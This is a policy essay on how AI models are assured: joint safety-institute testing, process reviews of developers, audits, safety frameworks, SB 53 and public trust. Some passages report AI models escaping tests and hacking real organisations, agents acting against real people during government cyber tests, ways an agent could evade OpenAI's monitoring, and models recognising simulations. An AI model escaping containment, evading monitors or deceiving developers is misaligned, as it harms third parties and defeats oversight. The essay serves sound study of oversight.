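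The second exercise is the most informative about national differences. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes it as an attempt to make tests work better across languages. The network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and also tested in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

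The safeguards' robustness varied by language and type of harm. The AI grader's agreement with the human graders also varied. The members concluded that they needed translations that fitted the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader and clearer guidelines for the human graders. So a poor result in Telugu could come from the model, the translation or the grader.

This makes the exercise weak evidence about regulatory culture. Different members supplied the expertise for different languages, so nobody can separate the effect of the tester's country from that of the language. A better design would give every institute the same model, prompts and language, much as the Basel Committee sent banks identical portfolios. The hacking part of the third exercise came closer because three members, including the AI Office, ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office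 contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But the members were more interested in problems of method than in comparing scores.

Politics affected these exercises more visibly than culture did. The United States helped to lead the first under President Biden, but it is not listed as a participant in the next two, which are reported in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (both Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). It remained in the network, however, and CAISI hosted the network's talks in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in later ones, as well as for good measurement (CAISI (2026)).

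### Are shared methods reducing national differences?

In July 2026 the network published its first common guide. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, check whether a benchmark has become too easy, and record every change they make to improve a model's performance. It says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do.

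The guide builds on a NIST document, so the members are converging on this subject partly by adopting American work. That fits an explanation based on copying better than one based on separate national traditions. However, the guide covers only tests that a computer can grade automatically. It leaves out the methods most relevant to frontier risks: red-teaming, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. The network plans to work on agents next.

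Members still specialise: alongside the guide, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole applications, Canada's about how much evaluators should disclose, and France's about working with limited resources. Singapore's choice continues its earlier work with companies that use AI. France's choice seems to reflect capacity more than a distinctive French view of evidence.

The British and American institutes have gone further than the rest by publishing a joint assessment of Kimi K3, but their separate measurements do not always match. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The most likely reason for the difference is that CAISI's figure combined several kinds of ability, while AISI's covered only hacking. Officials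 who read only the headline figures might attribute the difference to politics.

Government testers' methods are becoming more alike, at least for simple tests. This does little to make regulation more alike, because each government still decides how much risk to accept. The same score can lead to a fine in Brussels, a private conversation in London or no action.

### When a test causes harm

In July 2026, a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the test escapes that led to the EU's inquiries. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had reached three organisations.

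This has also happened in government testing. AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare two simulated networks, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations (AISI). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no harm had resulted. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

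AISI would rather discover such behaviour in a test than after release, so these incidents are not a reason for governments to stop testing. But they make testing more expensive, and smaller institutes may struggle to pay for secure facilities. Testers also have to weigh safety against how much they can learn. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour in September, it had other AI models simulate the whole environment, so that nothing the model did could affect anyone. But a model may find a simulation easier to recognise, and then its behaviour is less informative.

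A testing body therefore needs some process assurance of its own, because its tests don't measure whether it can contain the models it tests or whether its staff would notice if one got out.

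## Field studies: what reviewing a company's processes catches and misses

In October 2026, METR reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. One tester worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also learned that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Even a perfect evaluation of OpenAI's models would have missed this gap, because it was in the company's monitoring.

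Company records can also show who can stop a release and whether anyone acts on warnings, as in the invented case of Halden. A reviewer can use the same records to count the employees who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Reviewers can also examine a company's plans for models that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested.

Incident records are especially useful because they show how long a fault lasted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The gap involved known chemical and biological threats, and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. A tester could have found the gap by trying the right request, but would have needed the company's records to learn how long it had lasted.

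### Factories and hospitals

The best evidence that planning rules can work comes from American factories. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in 14 states that required companies to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. These laws cut the plants' reported releases by about 30 per cent, but the effect disappeared after roughly six years. Companies may have made the cheap improvements first, or the planning may have become a routine. The plants also reported their own releases, so some of the fall could come from changes in how they reported.

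Certified management systems have produced similar results. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20 per cent afterwards.

These results are encouraging for everyday AI harms, such as errors in hiring software, but less so for catastrophes. A factory has enough injuries for its managers to see whether a new procedure works, while a frontier developer may get no such feedback until its procedures fail badly.

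Organisations also behave better while inspectors are present. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered 1,984 hospitals. It found that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within thirty days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The patients were similar, so the staff probably took more care during inspections. The difference is small, but this is the human equivalent of evaluation awareness. An AI reviewer can partly avoid it by reading records that staff wrote before they knew a review was coming.

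### New York City's hiring law

The bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied compulsory AI audit. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require auditors to check for discrimination by age or disability.

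This calculation is technical assurance, and it has caused fewer problems than the process around it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, and those with unfavorable audit results have a reason to decide that they don't.

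Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that the law's vague definitions left auditors, software vendors and employers to work out what it meant. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

In December 2025, a later audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the regulator, the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations. The auditors found these weaknesses by reviewing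 the department's procedures, which bias audits don't cover.

### Grading the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers outside the companies, also scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate, specified which capabilities would make them pause development, or set up a systematic search for unknown risks.

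The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for existential safety, a category that includes plans for controlling much more capable systems.

These grades are a year old, and companies have rewritten their frameworks since. Anthropic's current version took effect in July 2026. A framework's grade is also only indirect evidence of safety, because a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or manage a risk well without publishing how. Nobody can hold a company to a limit it never set, so the grades are most useful for finding missing commitments.

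### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish since 1 January 2026, so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be breaking the law.

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against the company's intentions, and that these were missing. OpenAI said it had complied. It said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and it did not think this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

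More testing might have shown whether the model could work autonomously, but not what OpenAI had promised. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the group could not take the question to court itself.

There is little other evidence about the law's first year. Developers report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish anonymised summaries until 2027. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers to get round controls. SB 53 might not require a report if a model broke into another company's network without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. That is a serious gap, given the test escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

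### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most thorough published review of a frontier developer's internal records. It followed several smaller reviews. For one of them, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models were very unlikely to sabotage its work. The reviewers warned that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

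METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the work to four companies. In May, METR published the critical review of Anthropic's February risk report. Besides the weaknesses in the staff survey, the reviewers found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. They still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release. A review that checked only Anthropic's conclusion would have missed that the reasons given for it were inadequate.

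The autumn assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared measurements from its training runs and test results for unreleased models, and let METR question the staff who understood them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models, so it studied Anthropic's test results without running its own tests.

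METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had recently become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

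That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how to compare hard tasks with easy ones. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, making the later growth look too fast, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. "About twice" is therefore a judgment based on several kinds of evidence, not a measurement. Brinsa adds that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

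The interviews helped the team consider other causes of the faster pace. One researcher said staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Lorica reports that the team confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this could be consistent with only a doubling. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

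Models improve through computing power and better algorithms. Cotra estimates that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by 2² to 3², or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Her result is close to the staff's estimate, but her model is deliberately simple, and the staff's estimate came from an emoji vote.

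### What the documents alone would have missed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR also read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

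Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the company was to an important threshold. A reviewer with only the public report could have called it vague, but could not have known what was missing.

The public record of released models was also misleading. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that released models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared rather than a lasting acceleration. The internal models made a single jump much less plausible.

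| Question | Public record | What internal access added |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI doubled the pace of research? | "Not yet" | Anthropic thought it plausible |
| Was progress still accelerating? | A single jump could explain the released models | Unreleased models suggested a lasting change |
| When could a model start to speed up research? | Its public launch date | The date when most employees could use it |
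| Was faster growth in computing power the cause? | Little direct evidence | Internal figures ruled it out |

Most people still cannot check these conclusions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR admitted, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

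McCandlish's argument is partly convincing, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), which gave it commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. A reviewer with the legal power to demand the methods could address both concerns by reading them in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A regulator could request the same information more routinely.

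### A threshold that no test could settle

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the change is plausibly due to AI. On 6 November, she concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

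Anthropic's statements changed within days. In early November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the 10 November statement concerned where the company's research was going. Even an exhaustive test of Mythos 5.2 could not have settled where that research was going.

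METR's report, which came out on 5 November, could have prompted the change, given the timing. But Anthropic had already said that it might soon meet the threshold, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons to disclose important facts. METR's work at least gave outsiders an independent account to judge the announcement against.

### Weak criteria and dependent assessors

Vague criteria caused trouble in nearly all these cases. New York employers decided whether a tool "substantially" assisted them, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what its framework required, and Anthropic's threshold depends on what the company expects. The obvious remedy is to specify the measure, the data and the decision-maker in advance. For a threshold based on the capabilities index, that would include deciding whether other companies' models count, since that choice alone changes METR's estimate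 from 1.9 to 1.4. But with a rigid formula, a company could tune its models to the index.

The company under review usually chooses the assessor and often pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this arrangement at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

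The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most. But it suggests that an assessor's incentives can matter as much as the method, even when the job is to read an instrument. A process reviewer, who must judge whether a committee took a warning seriously, has much more room to be lenient.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply global brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when their teams had less training or experience, and when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the inspection. The first result matters for AI because reviewers need time inside a company to understand its research, but a long relationship may make them less critical.

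METR takes no fee and, as Chan and Huamani note, is funded by donations. But it still depends on Anthropic, which invited it in and could choose not to do so again. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the lighter review of another section of the August report. Anthropic vetoed nothing and made no redactions, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously. The White House accord also leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

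Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund would be the most direct remedy, but it requires enough competent assessors. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for eleven weeks) to study mainly one question at one company. At that rate, examining four risks at five developers twice a year would take about 1,100 person-weeks, or 24 full-time reviewers. The industry could easily afford that many, but people who understand frontier research well enough to review it are hard to find because the developers want to hire them too.

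Money is a less immediate problem for METR, which secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Security may be a bigger problem, because an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

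Narrow scope is easier to deal with, at least in principle. Readers can easily mistake a review of one section of a risk report for an endorsement of the whole company. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help readers tell whether assessors spent a few weeks with a document or months with internal data. The level should appear next to the list of models and risks that the assessors examined. It describes only how thorough the review was, so a company with a high level could still be dangerous.

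### How much a second method adds

Suppose a company has 1,000 safety problems, of which model tests miss 20 per cent and a process review misses 30 per cent. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for frontier AI. If the two methods fail independently, both miss 6 per cent of the problems (0.2 × 0.3), or 60. But if the review misses every problem that the tests miss, it adds nothing and 200 problems remain.

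In a more realistic, less extreme case, 100 of the problems concern an internal model that the company shows to neither team, so both teams miss them. Among the other 900 problems, the tests miss 100 and the review misses 200. If those failures are independent, both methods miss 900 × (100/900) × (200/900), or about 22. The total missed by both is about 122, twice as many as simple multiplication gives.

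The teams could not discover by comparing their results that the company had kept 100 problems from both of them. The testers would find 800 problems and the reviewers 700, with about 622 on both lists. The standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping samples is to multiply their sizes and divide by the overlap. This gives 800 × 700 ÷ 622, or about 900, which leaves out the 100 hidden problems.

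A third team with the same access could find some of the 22 problems but none of the 100 in the hidden model. If the company instead showed that model to the first two teams, and they reviewed it as well as they reviewed everything else, together they would miss only about 25 of the 1,000 problems.

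## Surveys and recognition: whose assurance is trusted

The public, foreign regulators and companies may each trust different assessors. Japanese companies, for example, tend to treat a ministry's guidance as an order. But at least half of the Japanese respondents in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) had low confidence that their government would develop and use AI in the public's interest. A company may comply because the ministry has power over it, so compliance is poor evidence of public trust.

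### Whom the public trusts to oversee AI

For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including 28,333 people outside the United States, whether they trusted the EU, the United States, China and their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The median for the EU was 54 per cent in the nine member states surveyed and 48 per cent elsewhere, so member states' loyalty explains little of the EU's lead.

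These answers probably reflect each power's general reputation more than knowledge of its rules. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83 per cent of respondents knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. The study covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Respondents could also agree with several options for who should regulate AI, and a majority agreed with each one, from international law (76 per cent) to a dedicated, independent AI regulator (64 per cent).

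In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal combined an aim (safety or innovation), an authority (government or technology companies) and a level (national or international). Varying these features showed how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents favoured safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the gap for either of the other features.

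| Country | Who should have authority? | National or international rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Government | International |
| Germany | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |
| China | Government | National |
| Brazil | Companies, slightly | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |

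Americans, Britons and Germans all preferred government to companies, although Jasanoff's account suggests that they trust different kinds of experts. They might want government oversight for different reasons, so the result does not refute her account. But the differences between countries fit the rival explanations better. People favoured international rules in every country surveyed except the United States and China, the two dominant AI powers. Lundgren and Tallberg also suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to govern complex technology, as in Brazil and South Africa.

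People can prefer government oversight without trusting it much. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in which 67 per cent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 per cent distrusted companies.

The Melbourne and KPMG study also complicates Porter's theory that distrusted officials adopt rigid numerical rules. Most Chinese respondents had confidence in their government's use of AI, yet China sets explicit pass rates for chatbots. Beijing's distrust of provincial officials could still explain the pass rates, and some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the state.

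All these questions concern institutions, so they test the cultural explanation only indirectly. The Melbourne and KPMG study came closer to methods when it asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Monitoring the system's accuracy and reliability, which is technical assurance, and training staff to use it responsibly, which is a matter for process assurance, both scored 84 per cent. Respondents can easily agree with every safeguard on a list, so this tie does not show that they would give a test result and a training record equal weight. A better experiment would describe the same model to Americans, Britons and Germans, and vary both what the assessor examined and who the assessor was.

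Assurance by an independent third party scored lowest of the eight safeguards, at 74 per cent. This result fits slightly awkwardly with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues for mostly private auditors under government oversight. They argue that governments would struggle to keep up with frontier models, and that private auditing prevents any single institution from having too much power over AI. However, when interviewees for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discussed who should issue a label, an unbiased third party was the most popular choice. They were not comparing the value of labels with that of other safeguards.

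### Do labels change anyone's mind?

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) compared a process label with a technical one. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and letting an adviser invest some of it. One group had a human adviser, and another had an AI adviser with no label. A third group had an AI adviser with a label from TÜV, a German brand best known for inspecting cars, which certified that the AI followed appropriate processes but not that it worked correctly. For the fourth group, the AI's label said that a mathematical proof guaranteed correct results, but not appropriate processes.

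On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI was 3.16 without a label, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, differences that could easily be due to chance. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two AI groups, but the differences in investment were not statistically significant either. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better. The researchers then told participants how their investment had done after five imaginary years, and this news affected trust much more than the labels had.

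The labels included a statement of their limits, which may have weakened their effect. Participants risked no real money. All were based in Germany, so the experiment cannot show whether labels work differently in other countries.

Earlier results are mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite one study in which seals increased trust in online shops and others in which labels had no effect. One proposed explanation is that a label helps only when people have little trust in a system beforehand. People also misread seals. In 1999 Houston and Taylor found that shoppers mistook WebTrust, a seal for a website's business and security practices, for a sign of good products. A customer could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a company's management rather than its models.

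Warnings seem to change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot designed to flatter its users. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people.

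### Regulators compare results but rarely accept them

The best evidence that one regulator trusts another is that it accepts the other's work in place of its own. EMA's *Mutual recognition agreement* defines the term as an agreement between two agencies to recognise each other's assessments, inspections or reviews. No such agreement appears to exist for frontier AI.

*Recital 127* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) allows the EU to recognise the results of a foreign conformity-assessment body if the body meets the Act's requirements and the EU has concluded an agreement for such recognition. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that reaching an agreement could be slow. The EU and the United States committed in August 2025 to negotiate mutual recognition of cybersecurity assessments. Ten months later, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still urging them to conclude a first agreement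 in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026).

Governments are more willing to share information. Britain and Canada agreed in October to exchange findings on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies went further in November by signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), in which they agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository. But the declaration does not oblige a government to accept anyone else's results, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

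A foreign assessor also needs access to models before it can produce results. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico this was "because they're American companies" and the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain lost access for political and security reasons, and the official's explanation did not mention the quality of its testing.

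### Must every country use the same method?

Jasanoff (2013) argues in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* against making every country assess risks in the same way. Subsidiarity is the principle that governments should make decisions at the lowest feasible level. Epistemic subsidiarity applies this principle to knowledge, protecting a country's legitimate preferences about how officials gather evidence and justify decisions, much as other principles protect its choice of voting system. Jasanoff describes three forms: coexistence, cosmopolitanism and constitutionalism.

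Coexistence lets each country keep its own methods as long as it does not undermine another country's choices. The EU took this approach to genetically modified crops, but bees flew between fields, so organic honey producers could not guarantee that their bees had avoided modified pollen. AI models cross borders even more easily. If one country's weak tests miss a danger in a model that anyone can download, every other country is exposed to it.

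Under cosmopolitanism, countries should understand the reasons for each other's decisions and respect those that do not threaten their own aims, as in mutual recognition. Jasanoff thinks unequal power usually hinders this. After the 1984 gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, an American judge sent the victims' case back to India, and the new theories of liability that Indian lawyers developed had no influence in the United States. The White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic shows a similar imbalance, because Britain could not test the newest American models without American consent.

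Constitutionalism places national differences within a shared set of principles that spell out each country's duties. This is the most demanding form, because governments would have to state what role science plays in their decisions, which most have never done. The Paris Declaration is a small step in this direction, committing its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards but leaving national authorities to set or recognise those standards.

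Support for common rules is growing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Common standards would spare developers from repeating similar tests and help countries that cannot afford their own testers. They would also make it harder for a government to defend weak testing as a national tradition. In the Basel Committee's exercise, banks' capital requirements for the same portfolio varied threefold, which shows that a number can mean little without a common procedure.

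Jasanoff's argument leaves room for a compromise. In 2003 she and several colleagues submitted a brief to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in a dispute over genetically modified crops. They argued that the science was uncertain and that countries disagreed about how to regulate the crops, so the WTO should check only that each country had deliberated properly. The WTO's panel was not persuaded. By the brief's reasoning, governments have a strong case for standardising hacking tests, which give fairly clear results, and a weaker one for standardising judgments about loss of control. However, Jasanoff mainly wants to protect arrangements that have proved themselves over many years, and a testing institute founded in 2023 has had little time to do that.

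### What insurers, buyers and developers ask for

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether assurance is accurate, because they pay when it is wrong. Some are avoiding the risk. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard American policy wording excluding generative AI from general liability insurance has been available since January 2026. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) finds that insurers are split on whether to cover AI, with no clear standard yet. Existing certificates and test scores evidently do not reassure all insurers, although a shortage of past claims could also explain their caution. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to develop the AI insurance market.

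*Why AI risk management starts with a written policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a risk expert's advice that companies facing these exclusions begin with a written AI policy. Such a policy is process evidence, and the advice applies more to businesses that use AI than to those that develop frontier models.

There is less evidence about what other buyers want. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that audits help customers check a supplier's claims before they buy, and that publishing the results encourages suppliers to improve. The argument is plausible, but it does not show how often customers ask for an audit or reject a supplier that fails one.

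Developers accept outside assessment but want to limit their obligations. In the Paris Declaration, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

### Does trust follow accuracy?

The German investment experiment shows that people can ignore a sound method. A mathematical proof covers every possible input, so it guarantees the property it proves more strongly than any set of tests. Yet a label citing such a proof earned no more trust than no label. Participants relied much more on one investment result, which could have been luck.

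*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that trust should depend on how a system performs as well as how carefully a company built it, as it does with cars. This is good advice for products that fail often enough for people to notice, but it is less useful for catastrophic risks, because a model that has not yet caused a disaster may not have encountered the conditions for one.

National reputation can matter more than technical quality. The Next Web describes a 2026 international poll suggesting that people can believe China builds the best AI and still not want to give it their data. A Chinese safety certificate, even an accurate one, would probably not change these people's minds.

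The PIP breast implants show the opposite error, because a certificate from a well-known company falsely reassured patients. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff lists seven questions that can help people decide how much to leave to experts, including what evidence the experts used, who oversees them and how they settle disagreements. Asking about the evidence would have been enough to raise doubts about PIP's certificate, because the certifier had never ordered tests of the implants.
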